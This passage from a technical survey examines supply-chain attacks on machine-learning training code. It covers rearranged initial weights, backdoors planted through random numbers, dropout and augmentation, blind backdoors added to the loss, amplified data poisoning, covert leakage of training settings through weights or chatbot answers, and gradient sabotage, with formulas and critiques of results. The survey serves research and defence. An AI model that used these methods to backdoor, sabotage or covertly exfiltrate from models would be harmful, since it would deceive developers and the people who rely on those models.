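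The experiments used small networks, and the CIFAR-10 models classified only about 40% of test images correctly. With ReLU, the most common activation function for hidden units, the CIFAR-10 attack failed even with known initial weights. The results are therefore weak evidence of how easily someone could reconstruct data from a large modern model. The contrast between known and unknown initial weights is still striking because everything else about the attack stayed the same.

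Balle and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get the initial weights from a fixed seed in published training code, or from a public model that the victim fine-tunes. An attacker who controls the library could instead make it always use a seed they chose. They could then recompute the initial weights of any model whose architecture they knew, without receiving anything from the victim's computer.

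Choosing the weights gives the attacker even more power. For a single image x, the gradient of the first layer's weights is δ₁xᵀ, as in the clothing example, and the gradient of its offsets is δ₁. If any entry of δ₁ is nonzero, dividing the matching row of the weight gradient by that entry gives x exactly. With a large batch, the division normally gives a blend of the images. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) studies a dishonest federated learning server that sets the shared weights so that many units respond to only one image in the batch. The server recovered more than half of the images perfectly from batches of 100 ImageNet photographs. It has to design these weights for the architecture, and it needs the participants' gradients. A malicious library in the victim's own program doesn't need this method, because it can read the images directly.

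### Four attackers compared

The published attacks assume quite different amounts of knowledge. Besides the three already introduced, the table includes *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), which adds a backdoor while a compiler turns a finished model into machine code.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker knows in advance | What the code can read | What the attacker does not know |
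|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | Initialisation | The usual distribution of initial weights | Layer sizes, initial weights, learning rate | The task and the data |
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | Loss computation | The task, likely architectures and general kind of data | The model, current batch, labels and gradients | The dataset, training settings and finished model |
| Clifford and colleagues | The compiler, or its part for one kind of hardware | The compiler and the trigger | The model's graph of operations | The training data and weights, which the attack does not need |
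| Rahaman and colleagues | A runtime extension | The runtime's source code, and a secret shared with a partner | Layer sizes, batches, labels, gradients and step counts | The full dataset. The partner has only the published model or its answers |

None of these attackers needs to know the victim's initial weights or seed in advance. The code of Grosse and colleagues needs only the shapes of the weight tables to sort the weights the library has just drawn. Advance knowledge is most useful to an attacker whose code can't read the values when it needs them, or who has no code in the victim's program.

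### Whether secrecy is a defence

Balle and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm because privacy through obscurity is "generally regarded as a bad practice". Cryptographers have long held that a system should remain secure when everything about it except the key is public. A model's architecture is hard to keep secret because there are few popular ones, companies often publish theirs, and a malicious library can read it from the program's calls.

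A secret seed doesn't help against a malicious library either, because the library has to use the seed. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.random* includes a function that returns the current state of the CPU's random number generator and another that replaces it. Any code in the program can call either function.

An unusual architecture can break an attack designed for a common one, so keeping the architecture secret may delay an attacker, but it is unlikely to do more than that. Boenisch and colleagues, for instance, designed their main attack for networks with a fully connected ReLU layer, though they extended it to convolutional networks without much trouble.

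The case for keeping seeds secret is stronger, since a seed can work like a key if it comes from a large enough range. Prabhu and colleagues recommend secret seeds, a large range and frequent reseeding wherever security matters. The reconstruction results support this advice, at least against outsiders who have only the finished model. But other attacks might succeed where this one failed, and fine-tuning a public model starts from known weights whatever the seed. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on hiding the initial weights, and even a weak setting stopped the reconstruction in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments. The guarantee does require that the attacker not know the noise, so the noise needs its own unpredictable seed.

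Researchers often publish their seeds so that others can repeat their experiments, which is a good reason to publish them when the training data is already public. A hospital training on patient records can record its seed privately and still repeat its own runs. But it shouldn't store the seed for privacy noise at all, because anyone who found that seed in its records could remove the noise.

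## Attacks through initial weights and random numbers

An attacker who controls the code that draws a network's initial weights can also choose where each weight goes. Grosse and colleagues ruined networks only by rearranging their random initial weights.

### Rearranging the initial weights

The attack needs two consecutive layers that use ReLU. Many networks have such a pair, including the three-layer version of the clothing classifier. Its first layer computes h as before, and its second computes

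y = max(0, W₂h + b₂)

About half of the weights in each table are negative. The modified library sorts them in two steps:

1. In W₁, it puts the negative weights in the upper rows and the positive weights in the lower rows. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the upper rows give negative sums, which ReLU turns into zeros. The upper half of the units in h is now off, while the lower half gives large positive outputs.
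2. In W₂, it sorts by column. Negative weights go where they will multiply the units that are on, and positive weights go where they will multiply the zeros.

Each unit in y then adds up large outputs multiplied by negative weights and zeros multiplied by positive weights. The total is negative, so ReLU turns it into zero too. Units that output zero get no corrections, so neither layer can recover. Only the offsets of the last layer still learn, and the network ends up giving the same answer for every picture.

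Reordering the weights does not change their mean, variance or histogram. Without tampering, random initialization would practically never produce this pattern. In the clothing classifier, the chance that all of the smaller half of the weights in W₁ would land in the upper rows is about 1 in 2^401,398.

Grosse and colleagues also worked out how reliably a unit switches off. Suppose that the weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and that the smaller half of them (r = 1/2) fills the upper rows. The weights in those rows then have

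mean μ_S = −σ√(2/π) ≈ −0.80σ

variance σ_S² = σ²(1 − 2/π) ≈ 0.36σ²

Let the inputs have mean μ_x and variance σ_x². For a unit with n inputs and zero bias, the sum before ReLU has

mean = n μ_x μ_S

variance = n(μ_S²σ_x² + σ_S²σ_x² + σ_S²μ_x²)

With n = 784 and σ_x² = μ_x², the sum has a mean of about −626σμ_x and a standard deviation of about 32.7σμ_x. The mean is therefore about 19 standard deviations below zero, and the chance that the unit switches on is around 10⁻⁸¹.

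Both σ and μ_x cancel out of this ratio, so the attacker doesn't need to know the scale of the weights or the brightness of the pictures. The data affect the ratio only through σ_x²/μ_x², and if that were four instead of one, the sum would still lie about 11 standard deviations below zero. The number of inputs matters more, and with the credit dataset's 14 inputs the distance shrinks to 2.6 standard deviations.

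The formula treats pixels as independent, which they are not in real pictures. This hardly affects the first layer, because almost all the weights in the upper rows are negative, and the sum of negative weights times non-negative pixel values cannot be positive.

### How much damage it did

A network that learned nothing would arouse suspicion, so Grosse and colleagues tested two weaker versions of the attack. For each setting, they trained 50 networks with different seeds and compared them with 50 unattacked networks with the same seeds.

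In the soft knockout attack, the library treats less than half of the weights as small, so that some units have a chance of staying on. The attack was hard to control. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, every network failed completely when the share of weights treated as small was above 0.3. At 0.25, some failed and others recovered. At 0.2, most reached normal accuracy but took longer to train. If a few units could still learn, training tended to repair the rest. A version for convolutional networks did more lasting harm, keeping accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 50%.

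The shift attack splits the weights evenly but offsets the pattern in one table by s positions, so the two tables no longer cancel completely. In a fully connected network, this leaves s neurons active. Twelve active neurons were enough to learn the clothing task at normal accuracy, so Grosse and colleagues left only four or eight active.

The best accuracy on Fashion-MNIST then fell from over 90% to about 50%, and the networks took around 50 epochs longer to reach their best accuracy. On MNIST, accuracy fell from over 98% to about 50%. The accuracy of LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1998, fell from 65% to about 50% on CIFAR-10 with a shift of eight in half of its filters. With a shift of four, most LeNet networks failed outright.

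A victim might try to fix the problem by changing the learning rate. On MNIST, this raised the best accuracy from 40% to 55%, still far below the normal 99%. Switching to another common initialisation rule or optimiser made little difference. The loss still fell unremarkably, and someone working on a new task may not know what accuracy to expect. Hardly any of the advice that Grosse and colleagues found on programming forums would have led a victim to check the initial weights.

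Whether the attack would work on a modern network is much less clear. The fully connected networks had only two hidden layers, with 392 and 49 units. Many current networks contain normalisation layers, which shift values back towards zero before ReLU and would probably switch many of the silent units on again. Many also have skip connections, which carry data around a layer. The victim can also escape the attack easily by starting from a public model's weights or drawing new ones with clean code. The attack is best understood as a low-effort way to waste someone's time and computing budget, or to leave them with a worse model than they could have had.

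### A backdoor made only of random numbers

An attacker who rearranges the initial weights cannot choose what the model gets wrong. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe an attacker who changes only the random numbers used in training and can then flip the model's answer on almost any input. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a loan classifier. The company follows the agreed algorithm on the bank's own data, and could prove that it did, but it chooses the random numbers itself. A tampered library could carry out the same attack by choosing the random numbers during training.

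The method that they attack is called random Fourier features. It approximates kernel methods, an older family of classifiers based on measures of similarity, at a lower cost. The classifier has one hidden layer:

f(x) = sign(Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ(x)), where φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Each gᵢ is a list of d random numbers from a normal distribution, and each bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. The library draws them once and never changes them. Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ.

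The attacker picks a secret list of numbers k, the backdoor key, and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is extremely close to nᵢ + ½ for some whole number nᵢ. To flip the model's answer on an input x, the attacker adds k to it:

φᵢ(x + k) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ) + 2πnᵢ + π) = −φᵢ(x)

Adding 2πnᵢ to a cosine's argument leaves the cosine unchanged because it is nᵢ full turns, and adding π, half a turn, reverses its sign. Every feature changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, and a refused loan becomes an approved one. This works for any weights wᵢ, including weights from a training method designed to resist manipulated inputs.

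Because gᵢ·k is not exactly a half-integer, the new sum differs slightly from the negative of the old one, so the sign may not flip for an input whose old sum is very close to zero. Goldwasser and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the trained classifier's sum is at least a small distance from zero for every valid input.

### Why nobody can find it by looking

The gᵢ vectors follow a distribution that cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. They cluster in thin, evenly spaced layers in the direction of k, but look like normally distributed random numbers in all other directions. Someone who knows k can see the layers at once, while someone who doesn't has to find that one direction among a vast number of possibilities.

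The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the pancakes from ordinary normal samples in high dimensions. This follows from assuming that a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE) is hard. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang had shown that an efficient solution to CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding fairly short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on such lattice problems being hard.

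Given this assumption, the argument is short:

1. Suppose that an efficient test could tell a model with the backdoor from a clean one by examining all the weights and the training data.
2. Take a set of gᵢ vectors without knowing whether they are pancakes or ordinary samples.
3. Build a classifier from them, train the wᵢ honestly and apply the test.
4. The result would show which kind of vectors they were, which contradicts the assumption.

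The backdoor is therefore white-box undetectable by any efficient test, including ones not yet invented. However, this guarantee covers only the model, not the library. A dishonest training company can keep its code private, but a tampered library is stored on the victim's disk, and its sampler needs access to the key k to build its vectors. Anyone who finds and understands that code could find k. Using the backdoor can also reveal k, since anyone who obtains both x and x + k can subtract one from the other and then flip the model's output on other inputs.

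Goldwasser and colleagues prove white-box undetectability for the cosine network above and for a network with a single hidden layer of random ReLU units. The second proof relies on the hardness of a different problem, sparse PCA (finding a hidden direction in which data vary slightly more than they should). Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to add a backdoor to any classifier by building in a check for a secret digital signature, but that backdoor is provably undetectable only to someone who can query the model without seeing its weights. Neither white-box result applies to an ordinary deep network, in which training changes every layer.

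### A working version

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, September 2026) presents a working version of the cosine construction. It needs only NumPy and SciPy, both standard Python packages. The main test used 64 input values, 10 of which the key changes, with 1,200 random features and 6,000 training examples. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one.

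Adding the key changed the model's answer for 86.9% of inputs, compared with 48.9% for a random key. The true key fell short of 100% because the program let gᵢ·k differ from a half-integer by up to 0.1. When Collins and colleagues reduced this tolerance to 0.001, the true key changed the answer for 99.8% or 99.9% of inputs, depending on the sampling method, while a random key still changed about half.

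Six statistical comparisons between the altered and clean models found no significant difference, and neither did tests at ten combinations of input size, key size and number of features. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Collins and colleagues tried to check that the tests were sensitive enough by running them on two clean models, which can only show that they don't raise false alarms.

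The proof applies as the number of dimensions grows, and Collins and colleagues say they do not claim that their small sizes are secure. They did not implement the argument that links CLWE to lattice problems, or test the model against an investigator who chooses each query based on earlier answers. They also did not address whether someone who logged the inputs could spot the same key recurring in them.

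The key is also limited in practice because, in the formal construction, it changes each affected coordinate by about 2. That may be small compared with the whole input, but a pixel that must lie between 0 and 1 cannot change by 2. Collins and colleagues note that the construction assumes the altered input is still a valid input for the model.

### Whether the backdoor survives further training

Training the model a little more leaves the backdoor intact if only the wᵢ change, because the sign flip doesn't depend on them.

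If training also changes the gᵢ, the products gᵢ·k will drift away from half-integers. A drift of a quarter is enough to make φᵢ(x + k) useless as a negative of φᵢ(x). In the main test by Collins and colleagues, k has a length of 2√10, or about 6.3, so each gᵢ, whose entries have a standard deviation of 1, would need to move only 0.04 in the direction of k. The backdoor therefore looks fragile, although ordinary training doesn't push the weights along k in particular, and the weights of a very wide network may barely move.

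Goldwasser and colleagues left this question open, and Collins and colleagues still listed it as future work in 2026. The Goldwasser paper does prove that specially built networks can resist gradient descent completely. The construction puts three copies of a network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight can affect only one copy, which the other two outvote, so the gradient for every weight is zero and further training changes nothing.

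This threat is weaker than it sounds. The proof uses units that output only 0 or 1, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere anyway. Anyone who inspected the model would see the three copies, and anyone who tried to fine-tune it would notice that it didn't change. The construction shows that a backdoor can survive training, but not that such a backdoor can also be white-box undetectable.

### Noise for robustness certificates

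Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest a defence that doesn't require finding the backdoor. The user adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than k, then x and x + k get nearly the same result. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger k. The defence also depends on a random number generator, which a library attacker may control.

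Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, attacked a closely related technique named randomised smoothing. It produces a certificate stating that, with high confidence, no change to the input smaller than a radius R will alter the prediction. If p_A is the probability of the most common answer among the noisy copies and p_B that of the runner-up, then

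R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In practice, programs set p_B to 1 − p_A. With σ = 0.25, a p_A of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.32, and a p_A of 0.99 gives 0.58. An attacker can therefore inflate the certified radius by making the noisy copies agree more often.

Dahiya and colleagues changed NumPy's random number generator in several ways. One version turned some negative noise values positive, and another moved some values closer to zero. Both make the noisy copies more alike. If all the noise is positive, for example, its standard deviation falls to 0.60σ, and it also brightens every copy by a similar amount.

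In a test on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each, the model's accuracy changed little. The largest inflation of a certified radius was 81-fold, but the true radius for that image must have been below 0.01, because the method cannot certify a radius above about 0.8 with 10,000 copies and σ = 0.25. This result came from making all the noise positive, which standard randomness tests detect easily.

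Two subtler settings inflated the radius by factors of at most 18 and 6, and by half or more for 9% and 7% of the images respectively. Such errors matter because people rely on the certificate to know which inputs are safe. In earlier tests on ImageNet photographs, an attacker had a 17% chance of finding a change that fooled the model when allowed up to 1.5 times the true radius, and a 53% chance at twice the radius.

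### Choosing the order of the batches

An attacker who controls the shuffling can choose the order of the training images without leaving any out. Order matters because the library computes each gradient at the weights left by the previous batch. With a learning rate of η, training on batch A and then batch B takes the weights from W to approximately

W − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

where g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two batches at W, and H_B is the table of second derivatives of batch B's loss. Reversing the order replaces the last term with η²H_A g_B. A single swap makes little difference, but training has thousands of steps. The factor η² also fits the finding by Balle and colleagues that the order matters more at higher learning rates.

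Shumailov and colleagues introduced data-ordering attacks in 2021. Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) write in *Dropout Attacks* that these attacks can slow learning or make the model learn only coarse features. Prabhu and colleagues add that reordering the data can undo earlier progress, plant a backdoor or make the model less accurate for particular groups of people. A harmful order depends on the data, so the attacker's code probably has to examine the images, or the losses they produce, during training.

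### Choosing what dropout removes

Dropout gives an attacker finer control. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, the attacker must drop the expected share of units and scale the others as usual, but can choose which units to drop. A crude attack that always dropped the first half of every batch reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 82.8% to 79.4%, but four more careful attacks worked better.

| Attack | What it drops | Needs image labels | Result |
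|---|---|---|---|
| Min activation | The units with the largest values | No | CIFAR-100 accuracy falls from 60.9% to 1.0% |
| Sample dropping | All units for images of one class | Yes | The CIFAR-100 model never recognises that class, and overall accuracy falls only from 60.9% to 59.7% |
| Neuron separation | A tenth of the neurons, for nearly all images | Yes | Precision for one CIFAR-100 class falls from 81.7% to 47.1% |
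| Blind neuron separation | The same, after grouping similar images | No | CIFAR-10 accuracy is between 73.4% and 81.5% instead of 82.8% |

Neuron separation is the most interesting attack because it does little visible damage. With apples as the target class, the attacker reserves a tenth of the neurons in one layer and trains them on only a handful of apple pictures. These neurons learn to favour the answer "apple" regardless of the picture. Dropout is off in the finished model, so they push every decision slightly towards "apple". The model then recognises 98.0% of apples, up from 80.2%, but precision, the share of its "apple" answers that are correct, falls to 47.1%. Overall accuracy is 61.2%, slightly above the normal average.

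These figures overstate the attack's effectiveness, because Yuan and colleagues compare the best of five attacked runs with the average of five normal ones. A dishonest cloud provider could keep the best run, but a library attacker can't choose among runs. The attack also needs labels, which the dropout function doesn't normally receive. An attacker could supply them by modifying the data loader too.

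Blind neuron separation needs no labels because it groups images that produce similar values in the network. However, the attacker can't choose which class to harm, and the effect varies greatly. In one run, precision for the affected class fell from 88.4% to 41.8%, but overall accuracy also dropped by more than nine percentage points, which the victim might well notice. In another, precision fell by less than five points. Min activation needs no labels either, but it is conspicuous, and models recovered quickly when the dropout rate was low.

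### Fixing the noise in an image generator

Random numbers remain useful to an attacker after training, for example in Stable Diffusion and other diffusion models, which start each picture from random noise. With a common sampling method, the picture depends only on the model, the written prompt c and the starting noise z:

picture = F(z, c)

*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the function that draws z with one that always returns noise the attacker chose. The attacker tries different noise in advance until the model produces a suitable picture for a particular prompt. When a victim types that prompt, the same picture appears. In tests on three versions of Stable Diffusion, the pictures had a similarity score of 1.00 (identical) in all 100 trials for each version. Some sampling methods add more noise at every step, but fixing the generator's seed made their output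 repeat exactly too.

The perfect score is unsurprising, because the same calculation with the same inputs should give the same output. It applies only when the victim types the prompt the attacker expected. With other prompts, the score was between 0.22 and 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for pictures made from independent noise. The attacker's noise clearly influences these pictures, but it doesn't determine what they show. A victim who entered the expected prompt twice would probably notice something wrong, since the two pictures would be identical.

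You and colleagues stopped the attack by supplying noise from a quantum random number generator, a device that measures unpredictable physical events. The quantum hardware is probably unnecessary, because the defense works by taking noise from outside the tampered function. They accept that the operating system's own randomness would also defeat the attack. Neither source would help if the attacker had also changed the code that receives the noise, since that code could discard it.

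## Attacks through the loss, augmentation and gradients

An attacker who controls only the random numbers usually has little influence over what a network learns. Controlling the loss gives far more influence, because training adjusts every weight to lower the loss. An attacker who modifies the code that computes the loss can therefore add their own task to the victim's training run.

### A second task in the loss

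Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built their blind backdoor on this idea. For each batch, the altered code computes the ordinary loss for the victim's task, the main task. It then makes a doctored copy of the batch. A function μ puts the trigger into each input x, for example by painting a few pixels over a photograph, and a function ν replaces the correct label y with the answer the attacker wants. The code computes the loss on this copy too and returns a weighted sum:

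ℓ_main = L(f(x), y)

ℓ_backdoor = L(f(μ(x)), ν(x, y))

ℓ_blind = α₁ ℓ_main + α₂ ℓ_backdoor

The victim's program still receives a single number and runs its usual backward pass and optimiser. The doctored images exist only in memory, for one training step, so a search of the dataset would not find them. The attacker can also add a third term to the loss that helps the trained model evade published backdoor detectors.

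Choosing α₁ and α₂ is hard for a blind attacker. If α₂ is too small, the model never learns the backdoor. If it is too large, the model does the main task badly and the victim throws it away. The right values depend on the data and the model, so the code has to find them during training. It uses the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), a general method for training one model on several tasks. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two losses, MGDA solves

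minimise ‖α₁g₁ + α₂g₂‖², with α₁ + α₂ = 1 and neither below 0

For two tasks, the answer is a short formula:

α₁ = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖², cut off at 0 and 1

Let d = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ be the combined gradient. Unless the cut-off applies, d·g₁ and d·g₂ are equal and positive (or both zero, if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions), so a small step against d lowers both losses by about the same amount. If the two gradients are at right angles and the backdoor's is three times as long, the formula gives α₁ = 0.9 and α₂ = 0.1, which keeps the backdoor's gradient from dominating the main task's.

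MGDA may matter less than this suggests. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared it with fixed, equal weights on a model with two backdoors. With MGDA, main-task accuracy was 96.0% and the backdoors worked 95% of the time. With equal weights, accuracy was 94.5% and the backdoors worked 93–94% of the time. They describe the gain in main-task accuracy as at least 3%, but these figures show about half that. Equal weights would still have given this attacker usable backdoors. MGDA seems more useful as protection against a bad choice of weights, which the attacker can't fix after release.

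### What blind backdoors can do

The tests covered several quite different tasks. ImageNet here means 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, which a network named ResNet-18 had to sort.

| Main task | Trigger | Behaviour with the trigger | Main accuracy, clean → backdoored | Backdoor accuracy, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | Answers "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
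| ImageNet, fine-tuned | One pixel | Answers "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | A toy in the scene | Answers "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Reading two-digit numbers | Pixel pattern | Adds or multiplies the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
| Counting faces | One pixel | Identifies a person | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Rating film reviews | A name | Answers "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

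The face-counting model is the most worrying example. Someone might install it to measure how busy a room is because it doesn't identify anyone. But when one pixel in the photograph is off, its outputs indicate which of four chosen people is present, or that none of them is, instead of giving a count. It is correct 62% of the time, which is impressive for a network not designed to recognise faces.

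This backdoor takes much more preparation than the one that outputs "hen". To make the doctored labels, the code must identify the person in each training photograph. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that it could read the photograph's metadata or run its own face classifier. The attacker would then have to choose the targets in advance and build a way of recognising them into the library.

In the film-review test, the trigger was the name of Ed Wood, a director famous for bad films. During training, the code replaced a random part of a review with the name and labelled the result positive. After training, anyone who mentioned Wood would unknowingly set off the backdoor. Few of the test reviews mention Wood, so the 98% must come mostly from reviews with the name inserted. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also found genuine, scathing reviews that the model rated as positive. The same method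 could make a program that screens job applications favour a particular name.

### The cost in time and memory

Normal training runs one forward pass and one backward pass per batch. The altered loss adds one forward pass and two backward passes to each batch it attacks, so attacking every batch would take two to three times as much computation. The attack also needs more memory, because each forward pass stores its own graph of operations. A defender with a trusted copy of the graph could look for the extra pass.

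The attack takes less compute if it starts only when the model has nearly finished learning. In the ImageNet run from scratch, the attack code did nothing until the loss fell below 2, which normally happened after the second scheduled drop in the learning rate, 60 epochs into a run of 90. If the attacker doesn't know the schedule, the code can measure how fast the loss is falling to decide when to start.

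The attacker can also attack only a tenth of the batches and replace half of the inputs in each. By the same count of passes, this adds at most about a fifth to the computation. A user would need to know quite precisely how long a run should take to find the extra time suspicious. With this attack, the film-review model's main-task accuracy was between 90.4% and 91.2%, depending on the training settings, compared with 90.7% to 91.4% without an attack.

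### Backdoors in augmentation code

Augmentation code gives an attacker even less access, since it normally handles only images and not the model. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates three ways to plant a backdoor through it.

In the simplest attack, the attacker applies an ordinary transform, such as a 45-degree rotation, to random images and relabels them as a single class of their choice. With rotation as the trigger, a model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned every rotated image to the attacker's class and was 94.7% accurate on normal images, slightly better than a clean model. Blurring and colour inversion each worked about as well. A vertical flip was less reliable and reduced accuracy by up to 3.2 percentage points.

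Users expect augmentation to rotate and blur images, so only the labels look wrong. Even the wrong labels may go unnoticed with CutMix, a popular augmentation that pastes part of one image into another and adjusts the label to match. A CutMix backdoor worked more than 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only 81–84% on MNIST. Blur is probably a poor trigger, because any out-of-focus photograph might activate the backdoor and make the victim suspicious.

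Another of their attacks leaves the labels unchanged and uses a generative network to make new training images from existing ones. When the input is a handwritten 1, the attacker's generator sometimes produces a 0 with the trigger on it. The image keeps the label 1, so the model learns to read any 0 with the trigger as a 1. Nobody can find this backdoor by reading the augmentation code, because it is in the generator's weights. But the attack reduced accuracy far too much, from 99.3% to 83.3% at best on MNIST and by 31 to 58 percentage points on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters.

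The cleverest version uses only genuine images with correct labels. It relies on AugMix, which applies several chains of simple transforms to an image and blends the results in random proportions. Training responds only to gradients, so a clean batch with the same gradient as a doctored batch teaches the model the same thing. The attacker's code therefore looks for blending proportions w that make the two gradients as similar as possible:

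minimise over w: ‖∇L(doctored batch) − ∇L(AugMix_w(clean batch))‖

Rance and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model normally for 10 epochs and then gave it just 10 batches made this way. With batches of 128 images, the trigger worked 95.8% of the time. But main-task accuracy fell from 83.8% to 79.1%, and the search, which ran 200 rounds for every batch, took noticeable time.

The attack also needs the model's gradients, which augmentation code doesn't have. Rance and colleagues instead used gradients from a second model that they trained alongside the victim's. They used ResNet-50 for both models and didn't show how well the attack works if the attacker guesses the wrong architecture. Code elsewhere in the library could read the victim model's gradients directly.

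### One poisoned image

The (A)iSpy extension does read them. Rahaman and colleagues used it to rescue a kind of data poisoning that normally fails. A partner gets a single doctored image into the victim's training data, perhaps through a public dataset. It has the attacker's trigger and label, plus a faint pattern c that the partner and the extension both generate from a shared seed:

x_poisoned = x_trigger + 0.05c

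The extension checks every image that passes through memory by computing

ρ(x) = (x·c) / ‖c‖²

This is close to 0.05 for the marked image and close to 0 for others. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. If each entry of c is +1 or −1, ρ for an ordinary image will typically be within about 0.01 of zero, so the marked one stands out even though the pattern is too faint to see. When the extension finds it, it does the following:

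1. It subtracts the pattern, so that the model learns the visible trigger instead.
2. It stores the image and inserts it into many later batches.
3. It multiplies the image's gradient by five, which kept it no larger than the largest gradient from clean data.

With one doctored image in CIFAR-10 and no extension, the trigger worked 0.3% of the time when it was a white square and 3.2% when it was a slight warping of the picture. The extension raised these rates to 97.2% and 97.7%. Rahaman and colleagues measured 94.7% and 96.1% on CIFAR-100, and 92.9% and 92.0% on ImageNet, although they claim more than 97% on those datasets too. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than two percentage points.

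The arithmetic also contains a mistake. With 200 repeats and a fivefold gradient, the image counts 1,000 times, which reportedly raises the share of poisoned data from 0.02% to an effective 20%. But one image out of 50,000 is 0.002%, so the effective share would be only 2%. Either the extension repeated the image about 2,000 times, or an effective share of 2% was enough.

The extension has enough access to make its own poisoned images, as the blind attacker's code does, but it relies on a separate one so that it need not contain the trigger or the target label. The attacker can choose both long after releasing the extension, and can choose different ones for different victims. Someone who analysed the extension would find only a way of recognising a noise pattern.

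### Leaking the training settings

The extension can also steal the settings of a training run, which an attacker might want if the victim spent weeks of computing time finding good ones. Rahaman and colleagues encoded the learning rate, optimiser, weight decay, warm-up and batch size in 14 bits. For each bit, the extension takes 1,024 large weights and adds them up with a secret pattern of plus and minus signs. It then nudges the weights so that the total falls in a range that stands for 0 or 1. Anyone with the secret can recover the bits by repeating the sums on the published model.

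They tried this three times on each of 19 combinations of language model and dataset, and recovered every bit. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, changed by at most 0.0024.

They also report that the bits survived 200 epochs of further training and one model's low-precision number format, bfloat16. This is hard to believe, because the step size they state limits the change in any weight to 0.0000005. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers around 0.2 are about 0.001 apart, so rounding should normally erase such a small change. Spreading each bit over 1,024 weights reduces random errors by a factor of 32, which isn't nearly enough. They may have read the bits from a higher-precision copy.

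If the victim offers only a chat service or similar access, the extension can hide the settings in the model's answers. Near the end of training, it adds odd questions with one-word answers that each stand for a setting, such as "Willow" for a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The partner later asks nine questions to recover the settings, and the recovered settings were correct for all 19 combinations. Five epochs of clean fine-tuning didn't remove these answers, but ten began to. This method is easier to notice during training because the extra questions make up 5–15% of the training text and the model trains on them for one to three additional epochs.

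The value of the stolen settings is less clear. Rahaman and colleagues compare them with a "default" that they drew at random from the same list of options. For LLaMA-2-7B on one dataset, perplexity was 11.0 with the best settings, 385.4 with the random ones, and 24.6 with no fine-tuning. A competent engineer would not keep settings that raised perplexity to more than fifteen times its original value. A fair comparison would use settings that an experienced engineer would try first.

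### Sabotage through the gradients

Some of the extension's attacks need no partner. One tries to make the finished model one to three percentage points less accurate than it should be. The extension records the largest gradient norm after the first ten epochs and waits until the norm has fallen well below it, a sign that training is nearly over. From then on, it adds random noise to every gradient:

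g̃ = g + ε, where ε has standard deviation a(1 − ‖g‖/‖g‖_max)√Var(g)

Here a sets the strength of the attack. The noise grows as training settles, when the learning rate is low and few steps remain to repair the damage. The victim sees a normal-looking training curve that levels off slightly too early, and would probably blame the settings. This attack doesn't depend on the task or the data, so the same extension could sabotage almost anyone's training.

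Another attack targets one kind of input, such as green cars. A tiny classifier inside the extension recognises them during training, and the extension changes their labels to "bird". Overall accuracy barely changes if green cars are rare.

### What rests on ONNX Runtime alone

Rahaman and colleagues first ran their main attacks as Python scripts, then rebuilt them as an extension for the training version of ONNX Runtime. With the white-square trigger, both versions had success rates of 97.1% on CIFAR-10, 94.8% on CIFAR-100 and 92.8% on ImageNet. The rates are identical because both versions started from the same trained model and used the same seed, data order and poisoned image. The match shows that the extension does the same calculation as the script, but it doesn't count as a second, independent success.

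The evidence that an extension can amplify a poisoned image through an official interface therefore comes only from ONNX Runtime's discontinued training version. The low overhead figures also come only from that version. Looking for the pattern took under a millisecond per batch, and storing repeated images took between 2.4 and 120 megabytes of memory. The other working extension, for TensorRT, attacks only inference. A PyTorch version would have to rely on hooks. It seems feasible, given that the scripts ran on PyTorch, but it might be easier to spot.

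### Models that store their training data

A model can store far more than its training settings, which fit into a few bits. Song and colleagues used four methods to hide the training data itself in models. The table shows these methods applied to the clothing classifier, which has 407,050 adjustable numbers, and its training pictures, which take up 6,272 bits each.

| Where the data goes | What the attacker needs afterwards | Room in the clothing classifier |
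|---|---|---|
| The lowest bits of each weight | The weights | 519 pictures, at 8 bits per weight |
| The size of each weight | The weights | 519 pictures, approximately reproduced |
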